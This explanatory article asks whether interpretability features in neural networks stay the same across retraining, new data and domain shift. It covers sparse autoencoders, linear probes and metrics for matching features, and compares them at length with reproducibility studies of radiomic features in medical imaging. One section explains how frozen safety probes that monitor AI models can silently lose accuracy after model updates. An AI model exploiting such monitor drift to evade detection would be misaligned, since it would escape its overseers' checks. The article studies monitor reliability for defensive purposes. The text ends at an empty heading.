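# Do the features found inside neural networks stay the same across retraining, new data and new domains?

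## What is a discovered feature, and what could it be stable against?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a stack of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers for the next. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, produces one such list at each layer for each token (a word or a piece of a word). Researchers call this list an activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, it is 4,096 numbers long. Training pushed these numbers towards values that improved the model's predictions, without anyone choosing what they mean. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they stand for.

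The field's usual unit of analysis is the feature, a direction in the space of activations that represents one concept, such as the French language or a request for something dangerous. Researchers now extract millions of features, and anyone who builds a safety tool on one assumes that it reflects the model itself rather than chance in the search that found it. The same feature may or may not turn up when someone repeats the search, uses other texts or updates the model, depending on which of these changes and how "the same" is defined.

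### Concepts as directions

Treat the 4,096 numbers as coordinates, and each activation becomes a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction in that space. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write an activation h as a weighted sum:

h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

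Each φ is the direction of one concept, and each α is the strength of that concept in the input. The dot product φ·h measures how far the activation h extends along that direction, which approximates α.

Researchers first looked for features in single coordinates, the network's neurons, but many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has coordinates by placing them along directions that are nearly at right angles. A reading along one direction then picks up a little of the others.

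Both ideas remain hypotheses. Barez and colleagues treat the linear one as an approximation that works in some settings, and it has known exceptions. For example, some models represent the days of the week on a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) use this case in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* to show that a feature may need two dimensions.

The word "feature" is ambiguous. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions and parts of circuits among the things the word can refer to. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse ambiguity, in which people sometimes mean the thing inside the model and sometimes the property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle and the second the content. Below, "feature" always means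 the vehicle, because a retrained model could keep the same content but carry it in a completely different vehicle.

### Two ways of finding a feature

A researcher who already knows which concept to look for can train a linear probe. The recipe is to collect examples with and without the property, record the activation at one layer for each, and fit a linear classifier:

score = w·x + b

Here x is the activation, w a list of learned weights and b an offset. A score above a chosen threshold counts as a detection. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests this way on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts that includes both a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. The labels determine what the probe is for but not how it works, since the classifier will use any cue that separates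 the two groups, including word choice.

The other method needs no labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries, called latents, out of a very long list. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard version, here with simplified symbols:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

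loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder matrix E maps x − c, the activation minus a learned offset, to one number per latent. The decoder matrix D rebuilds the activation by adding up its columns, the decoder vectors, each multiplied by the value of its latent. The first term of the loss is the squared error of the rebuilt copy x̂. ReLU and the L1 penalty make the latents sparse. ReLU replaces every negative value with zero, and the penalty, λ times the sum of the latent values, drives weak latents to zero during training. The penalty also shrinks the values of latents that should be active. Gao and colleagues avoid this shrinkage with TopK, z = TopK(E(x − c)), which keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

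Each decoder vector is a candidate feature direction, and the full set is the dictionary. The loss doesn't refer to concepts, so a person or another language model has to name each latent afterwards by reading the texts on which it is most active. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

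The two methods differ in how much their results depend on chance. A probe fitted by logistic regression, with the usual penalty on large weights, has exactly one best solution, and training that runs to the end will reach it from any starting point. An SAE's loss, however, has many local optima. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) attribute the disagreement between runs to training stopping at different optima depending on where it started.

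### Five things that can change

Suppose one latent of an SAE is active on legal citations such as 347 U.S. 483, which gives the volume and page of a US Supreme Court decision. This latent is invented, but Paulo and Belrose found a similar one for the abbreviated country name in such citations.

The smallest change is to retrain the SAE with a different seed, the number that fixes a training run's random choices, most importantly the starting weights. The language model stays frozen, and the SAE trains on the same texts in the same order. Latents have no natural order, so entry 5,000 in one dictionary need not resemble entry 5,000 in another. Researchers have to look for a latent's counterpart by comparing directions, and there may not be one. In one example, the matching procedure paired the Supreme Court latent with a latent for letters inside longer, often non-English words. Paulo and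 Belrose chose that pair to illustrate a failure, so it isn't evidence of how often failures happen.

The discovery data may also change while the model stays frozen. Court opinions are rare in web data but make up nearly all of a case-law dataset, so an SAE trained on case law could well learn separate latents for federal and state reporters. For a probe, the equivalent change is a new set of labelled examples.

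Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training its finished weights further on new material, for example to turn a raw text predictor into a chat assistant. The new model keeps roughly the same coordinates as the old one, so it makes sense to ask whether the citation direction has moved and by what angle.

When a developer trains a second model from scratch, different starting weights lead to different coordinates, even if the design and data are the same. Barez and colleagues explain why for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. No operation there singles out particular axes, so one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match and get the same computation. Directions from two such models can't be meaningfully compared number by number until somebody finds a map between the two spaces.

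The last kind of change is domain shift, where the model and the feature stay frozen and only the inputs change. For example, the citation latent, found on American web text, might be run on European judgments or computer code. People confuse this with a change of discovery data, which produces a second feature to compare with the first. Under domain shift there is only one feature, and we check whether it behaves the same way on the new inputs.

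### Three ways to persist

A feature can keep its direction, keep the pattern of inputs that activate it, or stay useful for a task. It can rather easily keep one of these properties and lose another.

A feature's direction can stay the same across retraining while the inputs that activate it change. Suppose an SAE retrained with a new seed has a decoder vector almost parallel to the old citation direction. The usual test, a cosine similarity close to 1, would count the two as the same feature. But the new dictionary also has a latent for Supreme Court citations alone. Because training favors sparse activations, the general latent now stays at zero on 347 U.S. 483. Barez and colleagues describe this as absorption, with the example of a "starts with S" latent that is inactive on the word "short" because a latent for that word activates instead.

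Retraining the whole model from scratch can have the reverse effect. The new model may well have a latent that is active on exactly the same citations, even though the raw cosine between the new and old directions is near zero, as it would be for two random directions in thousands of dimensions.

For example, a law firm uses the feature to find every case citation in a chatbot's answers, so that a clerk can check that the case exists. The firm then opens an office in Luxembourg, where the EU's Court of Justice numbers its cases in the style of C-311/18. The tool misses these new citations, even though the model and the direction are unchanged and the latent is still active on every string that activated it before.

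A probe can also remain useful after the underlying direction changes. Tsatsos took probes from four base models and applied them, unchanged, to models that developers had trained further from those bases. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but on XSTest the probes' AUROC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores above a random safe one, changed by at most 0.027. The score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along w, and a 30-degree turn by itself still leaves 87 percent of the gap between the classes along the original direction. However, AUROC does not depend on a threshold, which a tool needs if it has to answer yes or no.

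Even the term "direction" needs care. Yao and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about a representation should state which changes only redescribe it. They also point out that a concept's direction and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, although both are lists of 4,096 numbers. If one axis of the space is stretched to twice its length, the concept direction's component along that axis doubles, while the probe's weight there has to halve to keep the score the same. The cosine between the two therefore depends on the choice of units.

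Disagreement between two runs may not be a fault. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition, just as an animal need not be "really" organs or "really" cells. Paulo and Belrose likewise conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up the space rather than a complete inventory. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives this view some support, since it finds that latents that fail to reappear individually can together span a subspace that does reappear. This is a good answer for someone who wants to understand a model, but it is much less help to someone who needs a monitor to keep detecting the same thing next month.

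### The same problem in medical imaging

Radiomics, a branch of medical imaging, faced the problem of feature stability first. Its software takes an outlined region of a scan, usually a tumour, and computes hundreds of numbers, also called features, from the region's brightness, shape and texture, in the hope that some of them predict how the patient will fare. These features depend on things like the scanner and the thickness of the image slices, and Jha, Mithun and colleagues (2021), in *Repeatability and reproducibility study of radiomic features*, warn that a feature that is useful on one dataset may lose its value on another. Avanzo, Soda and colleagues (2026), in *Robust radiomics*, give this variability as one reason why no published study has yet prospectively used a radiomic model as a routine aid to clinical decisions.

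What radiomics has to lend is, first of all, a distinction. Repeatability is agreement between measurements under identical conditions: the same patient, the same machine, a short time apart. Reproducibility is agreement when the conditions differ. Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, write the measured value as a sum:

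Y = X + δ + γ + (γδ)

X is the true value, and δ is the error that varies from one repeat to the next. γ is a shift that a new scanner or site adds equally for every patient, and (γδ) is a shift that it adds more for some patients than for others. A test-retest study on one machine can estimate the spread of δ but cannot reveal γ, no matter how many scans it includes.

For features in neural networks, a new seed is the closest thing to a repeat scan, and the other four changes concern reproducibility. The analogy is limited because a new SAE run changes a feature's definition, whereas a new scanner changes only the value of a radiomic feature, whose formula was written in advance. After a new SAE run, one must first decide which of the new latents, if any, counts as the old one. The analogy fits well when somebody applies a frozen feature to an updated model, because the formula stays the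 same and the updated model corresponds to the new scanner.

### A monitor that nobody rebuilds

An activation monitor is in this position. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. That work contributed to the probes now running in the public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive because they use activations the model computes anyway, so they add almost nothing to the cost of running it. Having a comparable language model read every conversation could double that cost.

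A developer chooses the weights and threshold of such a probe using the data available at the time. Even if these then stay frozen, the inputs and the model can change. Users paste in longer documents, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did not carry over to long ones. Each of the four base models that Tsatsos studied had at least two successors within months. Building a new probe for every successor means gathering labelled prompts, extracting activations and fitting again, so developers are tempted to keep the old one.

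A stale probe still returns a score without any warning, because it multiplies each new activation by the same weights. A low score could mean that the request is harmless or that the direction no longer represents what it once did. A monitor has to be useful at the threshold set in advance, and measuring that requires newly labelled examples. It is tempting to compare directions or activation patterns instead, because comparing directions requires only the weights of the two dictionaries or probes, and comparing activation patterns requires only unlabelled text.

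## How is agreement between two sets of features measured?

Researchers can compute a radiomic feature for the same patients on two scanners and compare the values directly, but they have to pair SAE latents before comparing them. Even in the simpler radiomic case, a single agreement score can hide a lot.

### When every feature keeps its identity

Pearson correlation, the obvious score, equals 1 whenever the paired values lie on any rising straight line. Vallejos (2026) explains in *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* that agreement instead means closeness to the 45-degree line, where both values are equal. If a new scanner doubles every value, its readings correlate perfectly with the original scanner's but are wrong for practically every patient.

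Lin introduced the usual remedy, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989):

CCC = 2s_XY / (s_X² + s_Y² + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

Here s_XY is the covariance of the two sets of readings, s_X² and s_Y² are their variances, and x̄ and ȳ are their means. The last term penalises a shift in level. Suppose a texture feature has a mean of 10 on scanner A and 12 on scanner B, with a standard deviation of 2 on both and a Pearson correlation of 0.95. The covariance is 0.95 × 2 × 2 = 3.8, which gives

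CCC = (2 × 3.8) / (4 + 4 + 2²) = 7.6 / 12 = 0.63

The CCC also equals the Pearson correlation multiplied by a correction for bias, here 0.95 × 0.67, so nearly all of the loss comes from the two-unit shift. The patients stay in almost the same order, but a fixed threshold depends on the values themselves. If a clinic treats every value above 12 as high risk, and the values follow a bell curve, it will flag about 16 percent of patients on scanner A and 50 percent of the same patients on scanner B.

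A Bland-Altman analysis expresses the same problem in the feature's own units, as the mean difference between the readings plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences. In the example, scanner B reads between 0.8 and 3.2 units higher for about 95 percent of patients, which suggests that subtracting 2 from its readings would remove most of the disagreement.

Radiomics papers often report the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) instead. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, define it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Their absolute-agreement form is

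ICC = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_c² + σ_v²)

where σ_r² is the variance between patients, σ_c² the variance due to bias between scanners and σ_v² the remaining noise. With many patients, the example has variances of 3.8, 2 and 0.2, so this ICC is also 0.63. The consistency form leaves σ_c² out of the denominator and gives 0.95. Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when there is bias, because the gap between them reveals it.

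Studies differ in which form of the ICC they use. *Quantitative MRI-based radiomics analysis identifies blood flow feature associated to overall survival*, a study of rectal cancer, uses the absolute-agreement form, while *Effects of alterations in positron emission tomography imaging parameters on radiomics features* uses the consistency form. Both apply the same scale, on which 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate and above 0.9 is excellent, so the texture feature in the example would be moderate by the first method and excellent by the second. The scale is a convention, and *Impact of Different Energy Levels of Virtual Monoenergetic Reconstructions on Radiomic Features* notes that no universal standard exists and uses 0.9 for the CCC.

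Both coefficients also depend on how much the patients vary. If the same two scanners measured a more varied group, whose values had a standard deviation of 6, the CCC would rise to 0.94 even though the shift and noise were unchanged.

Estimates of agreement are less certain when samples are small. Demircioğlu (2025), in *Rethinking feature reproducibility in radiomics*, simulated studies of different sizes and warns that judgments about which features are reproducible may be unreliable with fewer than 50 cases. For the texture feature, a study of 20 patients would give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.43 to 0.77, which runs from poor to good on the verbal scale. With 200 patients, the interval would narrow to 0.58 to 0.68.

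### Pairing latents by direction

For SAE latents, the usual measure of likeness is the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors u and v, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The sign matters because a latent's value cannot fall below zero, so a latent can't replace one that points the opposite way. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) keeps the sign for SAEs and drops it only for principal components, whose signs are arbitrary.

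Two dictionaries of 16,384 latents produce about 268 million cosines, and the researcher needs a rule for choosing pairs among them. The two common rules can disagree even on two tiny dictionaries, A and B, with these invented cosines:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.10 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with its closest latent in B. Here A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, and the average of their cosines, known as the mean maximum cosine similarity, is 0.85. B2 does not affect this score. Pairing each latent in B with its closest latent in A gives 0.75 instead.

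Hungarian matching pairs each latent with only one partner and chooses the pairs with the highest total similarity. Pairing A1 with B1 would leave A2 with B2, for a total of 1.00. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 1.40, so the method chooses those pairs even though A1 is closest to B1. The mean similarity is now 0.70.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a mean of this kind as a standard metric, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient:

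PW-MCC(A, B) = max over π of (1/n) Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|

Here n is the number of latents in each dictionary, and π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The formula drops the sign of the cosine, so two latents pointing in exactly opposite directions would count as a perfect match.

The choice of rule matters much less on real SAEs than in the invented example. Paulo and Belrose found that Hungarian matching paired most latents with their nearest neighbours. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, the two rules produced sets of matched latents with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

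Averaging is a bigger problem, because very different dictionaries can have the same PW-MCC. Suppose half the latents in a dictionary recur exactly and the other half have only chance partners, at a cosine of about 0.15. The PW-MCC is then 0.58, the same as for a dictionary in which every latent has a mediocre partner at 0.58. Paulo and Belrose found two peaks in the real distribution, one of close counterparts and one of poor ones, so the SAEs they studied are closer to the first case. Researchers therefore often count the latents above a cut-off, usually 0.7. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to networks that solve physics equations, usefully reports the mean, the median and the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

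The count also depends on which vectors have to match, so two papers that both use a cosine threshold of 0.7 can be applying different tests. Paulo and Belrose call a latent shared only if the encoder and decoder matchings give it the same partner and both cosines reach 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside a looser one that compares only decoder vectors.

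### What chance and dictionary size contribute

In 768 dimensions, the width of OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 1/√768, or 0.036, away from zero. The best match for one direction among 16,384 random ones has a cosine of about 0.14, or 0.15 ignoring sign, so a cosine of 0.7 is far above what chance would produce. With only a few dimensions, 0.7 would be very weak evidence of a match. One of the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues has 16 features in 8 dimensions, where the best of 16 random directions typically reaches about 0.68, ignoring sign.

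Latents in real dictionaries, unlike those in random ones, bunch together in some regions of the space. To allow for this, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, randomly rotated one of two dictionaries. This keeps all the angles inside that dictionary but destroys its correspondence with the other, and afterwards no pair reached 0.7. The control is fairly lenient, because rotation also removes any preference the two dictionaries share for the same region. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* instead trains SAEs on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights. The share of stable latents collapsed across a wide range of cut-offs, so the SAE training procedure doesn't create the agreement by itself.

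Two runs can also agree because they started from the same initialization. Earlier work succeeded in matching SAE latents across adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned that those SAEs had all started from the same seed, and they suspect that the success depended on this. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) attributes the reported stability of one SAE design to its initialization and the design of the metric.

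Dictionary size has a large effect on the share of latents that match across seeds. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025), about 93 percent of latents matched in an SAE with 15 latents, compared with roughly 30 percent in the large SAE that Paulo and Belrose trained on Llama 3 8B. With 15 latents, 93 percent is 14 matches, and each latent changes the score by almost 7 points.

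A larger dictionary can score low even when it has learned the true features. Song and colleagues generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 latents on it. The SAEs recovered the true features with a mean cosine of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. With twice as many latents as features, several latents could match one feature well, and different runs learned different ones. A low score between two runs is therefore weak evidence that either run learned the wrong features.

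### From a continuum to "stable" and "unstable"

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to a fairly wide angle, 46 degrees. Two latents with best matches at 0.69 and 0.71 get opposite labels even though those angles differ by less than two degrees, while latents at 0.71 and 0.99 get the same label. The two peaks that Paulo and Belrose observed make the cut-off less arbitrary, because fewer latents lie near it.

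Some evidence suggests that latents with higher cosines tend to be closer in meaning. Song and colleagues had one language model write explanations for paired latents and another rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. But the top group includes cosines up to 1, so we can't use this result to choose between thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9.

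With more than two runs, a researcher can ask how often a particular latent comes back. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* defines its reappearance probability as the chance that a newly trained SAE contains a latent with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. The procedure is to train N + 1 SAEs that differ only in seed, take one as the anchor and count the number X of other SAEs in which the anchor's latent finds a match. If the seeds are independent, X follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin, and the estimate is

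p̂ = X / N, with standard error √(p(1 − p)/N)

The main experiment used 96 SAEs, so N is 95 and the standard error is at most 0.05. All the runs used the training data in the same order, so p is the probability that a latent survives a change in starting weights only. Lim and colleagues also kept the order fixed, and they think this probably makes latents easier to match.

A latent is then labelled stable if the probability p̂ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. In the main setting, more than a third of latents get neither label. Raising the cosine cut-off shrinks the stable group and enlarges the unstable one for every type of SAE tested, but the ranking of the types stays the same.

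Lim and colleagues define "stable" more loosely. In their main experiments, a latent is stable if it has a match in both of two other SAEs. A latent with a true reappearance probability of 0.7 would pass that test 49 percent of the time. The stricter definition requires matches in 91 of 95 SAEs, and the same latent would have almost no chance of meeting it. Percentages of "stable" latents from the two papers are therefore not comparable, even at the same cosine cut-off.

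### Comparing what latents do

The most important facts about a latent are usually when it is active and what it changes. Lim and colleagues compared activation patterns to check whether latents in crowded regions had been matched to a neighbour of their true counterpart. The activation values of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90 across tokens, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match. At least in those small language models, latents matched by direction usually had similar activation patterns too.

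Another way to pair latents is by their activation patterns. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) records each latent's mean activation on each of 50,000 images and pairs the latents whose lists are most alike. Several dictionary-learning methods ranked in the same order under this rule as under decoder matching. That is reassuring for choosing between methods, but the order could stay the same even if many individual pairs changed. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) represents each latent by the 500 activations on which it is strongest and measures how far one latent's set of activations would have to move to become another's. It uses this distance to match latents from different layers.

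Correlation between activation values ignores differences in scale. If a latent's counterpart is active on the same tokens at half the strength, the correlation is still perfect, but a threshold set for the old latent will miss many of the cases it used to catch when applied to the counterpart.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, compares effects instead. The experiments use two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablates a latent, which means subtracting its contribution from the activations at one layer and running the rest of the model, and then separately ablates its Hungarian match from another seed. If δ is the change in the model's output from the first ablation and δ′ the change from the second, the error is

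ε = Σ‖δ′ − δ‖² / Σ‖δ‖²

A pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the two changes may differ by up to half the size of the first. Between 12 and 70 percent of matched pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. None passed when Li shuffled the matches among the trained latents or used SAEs whose decoder directions had stayed random. A related test, substitution, replaces the original's contribution with the match's and checks how much the output changes.

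Li also scrambled copies of the SAEs so that every latent kept its decoder vector but got another latent's encoder. None of the 640 pairs passed the test, even though each pair had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 and any metric based on decoders alone would have shown perfect agreement.

The same error, measured at the edited layer rather than at the output, splits into three parts:

layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

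Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ measures how similar the two latents' patterns of values are across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. The layer error is small only if all three are close to 1. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 has a layer error of at least 0.51, twice the tolerance, even if the two latents are active on exactly the same inputs. The layer error predicted the result at the output for all but about 1 percent of pairs.

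Li fitted cosine cut-offs to predict which ablations would carry over, and the best values were 0.96 for the decoder and 0.71 for the encoder. These values come from image models and may not suit language models. They also depend on the tolerance of 0.25, which Li chose in advance. In the setting with the most passes, a tolerance of 0.1 would have lowered the share that passed from 70 to 61 percent, and a tolerance of 0.5 would have raised it to 75 percent.

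## What did radiomics find when it tested its features?

Radiomic features often fail to reproduce, even though they don't have the matching problem that SAE latents do. Many give similar values when the same machine scans a patient twice, but not when the machine, its settings or the outline of the tumour changes.

### From the scanner to the feature

Computed tomography (CT) builds a three-dimensional image from X-rays. The operator sets the slice thickness and the tube current, which affects image noise. The operator may also inject a contrast agent that brightens blood vessels and some tumours. In magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), brightness values also have no fixed unit, so the same tissue can have quite different values on two machines.

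Software then reconstructs the image from the raw measurements. Many newer algorithms suppress noise, but they can also smooth away fine structure in the tissue. Next, a radiologist or a program outlines the tumour, a step called segmentation. Later steps use only the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) inside the outline, so an outline that is too large mixes healthy tissue into the result.

The next processing step, resampling, converts the voxels to a common size by estimating brightness at points the scanner did not measure. Discretisation then sorts the brightness values into bins. If the bins are 25 units wide and start at zero, voxels of 24 and 26 land in different bins, while voxels of 26 and 49 land in the same one. A small shift in brightness can therefore move many voxels into different bins.

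Finally, the software computes the features. Shape features, such as volume, depend only on the outline. Intensity features, such as the mean, summarise the brightness values regardless of position. Texture features describe how the values vary from place to place. For example, the grey-level co-occurrence matrix (GLCM) counts how often each pair of brightness levels occurs in neighbouring voxels, and about two dozen features summarise those counts. Most studies reach a thousand features or more by repeating the intensity and texture calculations on filtered copies of the image, which bring out edges or details of a certain size.

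Pfaehler, Zhovannik and colleagues (2021) reviewed 42 studies in *A systematic review and quality of reporting checklist for repeatability and reproducibility* and found that differences in image acquisition, reconstruction, segmentation and resampling all made features unstable. Texture features were usually less robust than shape and intensity features, though a few studies found the opposite. The threshold for an excellent intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) ranged from 0.5 in one study to 0.85 in another, which makes it hard to compile a general list of robust features.

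### Rescanning patients and changing scanners

Jha and colleagues tested the same 1,080 CT features under several of these changes. The features come from only 90 formulas, each applied to the original image and 11 filtered copies. For repeat scans, they used RIDER, a public dataset of 32 people with lung cancer who were each scanned twice, about 15 minutes apart. They also scanned a phantom, an artificial test object, on three scanners at six settings, and compared three protocols in 104 lung cancer patients at their own hospital.

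| What changed | What the scanner imaged | Features with an ICC of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (rescan after 15 minutes) | 32 patients | 82% |
| Nothing (rescan after 30 minutes) | Phantom | 45% |
| Tube current and slice thickness | Phantom | 30% |
| Scanner | Phantom | 14% |
| Slice thickness | 104 patients | 47% |
| Contrast agent and tube current | 104 patients | 14% |

The gap between 82 and 14 percent reflects a switch from patients to a phantom as well as a change of scanners. On the phantom alone, the share fell from 45 to 14 percent. Both figures may be low because Jha and colleagues measured only a single sphere of water within the phantom. Water has practically no texture, so the sphere's texture features mostly reflect noise, and they acknowledge that it is too simple to stand in for a tumour. The scanner comparison also includes other differences, since one of the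 three machines used a different reconstruction algorithm and, in half of the protocols, slightly thicker slices.

Among the patients, the contrast agent had a larger effect than slice thickness. (The paper's abstract gives the opposite order, but its results and discussion support this one.) The agent may not account for the whole loss, because the scans without it also used a higher tube current. When slice thickness differed, more than half of the features fell below 0.9, even after every image was resampled to the same voxel size.

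All these figures use the consistency form of the ICC, which ignores a constant shift between measurements, so the absolute-agreement form would probably have given lower percentages.

Jha and colleagues combined the tests by taking each feature's median ICC over the repeat scans and its median ICC over the changes of scanner and protocol. Both medians were above 0.9 for 138 features, or 13 percent. This rule is more lenient than requiring a feature to pass every test, because a feature could fail one comparison and still have a high median.

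Some of the 138 features were stable because they tracked tumour volume, which had a median ICC of 0.99, so they added little information beyond volume itself. Removing 30 such features left 108. Even these probably provide far less information than 108 independent measurements would, because the 50 most repeatable features in the study correlated strongly with one another.

The 82 percent may not carry over to other patients either. *Test–Retest Data for Radiomics Feature Stability Analysis* found that 446 of 542 features agreed better between repeat scans in RIDER than in a set of rectal cancer scans. The time between scans matters too. In *¹⁹F MRI radiomic features*, a study of MRI that images fluorine instead of hydrogen, 49 percent of 2,013 features were stable on a phantom within one session, but only 25 percent across sessions. A second scan a few minutes after the first is therefore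 a fairly easy test of stability.

Changing the protocol or software on the same scanner can also reduce agreement between feature values. Zhong, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Robustness of MRI Radiomic Features in Four Abdominal Organs*, scanned 37 volunteers on one MRI machine, using a conventional and a faster protocol, each with standard and deep-learning reconstruction. Measured against the conventional protocol with standard reconstruction, mean ICCs for the liver, spleen and kidneys were between 0.52 and 0.68. When only the reconstruction changed, they were between 0.59 and 0.68.

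The volunteers did not have a second scan with everything unchanged, so these results lack a baseline, and some of the loss may come from breathing and movement. The volunteers were also mostly healthy, and an ICC is lower when the organs are similar, even if the measurement error stays the same. The features' median coefficients of variation (the standard deviation across the four scans divided by their mean) were only 9 to 18 percent. Zhong and colleagues consider that adequate, although they call the ICCs low.

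*Multi-institutional MRI-based radiomic pilot study to measure the variations between scanner vendors* (Duong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured differences between machines with a 3D-printed phantom made of plastic grids and egg-shaped shells, packed with vitamin D capsules. The team scanned it ten times on each of several machines from different vendors and picked out features that varied by less than 10 percent across the ten scans. All but two of these features had clearly different values on different scanners. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, the repeat error δ was small and the scanner shift γ was large. The scanners also ran with different settings, so the hardware may not be the only cause.

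Even two scanners of the same model with the same settings agreed on only some features. With one type of scan, 80 of 107 features had an ICC above 0.9, but with another only 22 did. Duong and colleagues calculated these ICCs from five objects. They averaged ten scans of each object, which removes much of the noise, so single scans would probably agree less well.

The material being scanned also matters. *Understanding Sources of Variation to Improve the Reproducibility of Radiomics* describes earlier work in which researchers scanned a phantom with ten cartridges of different materials on 17 CT scanners. The variation in results depended on both the feature and the cartridge, so a feature that is stable in one kind of tissue may not be stable in another.

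### Redrawing the outline

Overlap between two outlines is usually measured by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume they share divided by the sum of their volumes. It can be low for prostate lesions on MRI. For *In vivo variability of MRI radiomics features in prostate lesions*, Zhang, Neelsen and colleagues (2025) had one reader outline 87 lesions twice, more than six months apart. The average Dice coefficient was about 0.63 between that reader's two sets of outlines and 0.53 between two different readers. At 0.53, two outlines of equal size share only about half of their volume.

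In the same study, the 43 men left the scanner, waited a minute or two and were scanned again. Of 321 features, 64 reached a CCC of 0.75 in every comparison. These included 52 of the 107 features from T2-weighted images, which show anatomy in fine detail, but just 12 of the 214 from diffusion images, which measure how water diffuses through tissue and have larger voxels. However, only the diffusion features also had to agree across two scanning techniques to count as stable.

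The count of 64 somewhat overstates how stable the features are, because Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of putting the brightness values on a common scale and kept the one that gave the most stable features. For the T2 images, that method gave 52 stable features, while the alternatives gave between 39 and 46.

Features of lung nodules depend much less on who draws the outline than features of prostate lesions do. *The impact of Inter-observation variation on radiomic features of pulmonary nodules* compared different readers' outlines and found that 86 percent of 1,246 features reached a concordance of 0.75 and 61 percent reached 0.90. This is probably because a nodule stands out against the air-filled lung around it, while readers often have to judge where a prostate lesion ends.

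Two outlines of an organ can overlap well and still give different feature values. When Zhong and colleagues compared a program's outlines of abdominal organs with a radiologist's corrected versions, the Dice coefficient was between 0.77 and 0.91, but the mean ICC of the features was only 0.54 to 0.71. Between two radiologists' corrected outlines, the mean ICC was 0.88 to 0.97, though both radiologists had started from the same automatic outline, which makes agreement easier. The uncorrected automatic outlines gave slightly better agreement between protocols than the corrected ones. A hospital could therefore use either method consistently, but it would have problems if it developed a model with one and applied it with the other.

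Researchers test whether features stay the same when the outline changes far more often than when the patient is scanned again. Gitto, Cuocolo and colleagues (2024), in *CT and MRI radiomics of bone and soft-tissue sarcomas*, reviewed 55 studies and found that 32 had checked whether their features were reproducible. Thirty of these used repeated outlines, and the other two shifted or deformed the outline by computer. None relied on a second scan. A second outline needs only the existing image, while Zhang and colleagues point out that a second CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation and that MRI time is expensive. As a result, a paper can report that its features are reproducible when nobody has checked them on a second scan, from either the same machine or a different one.

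### What a common standard could fix

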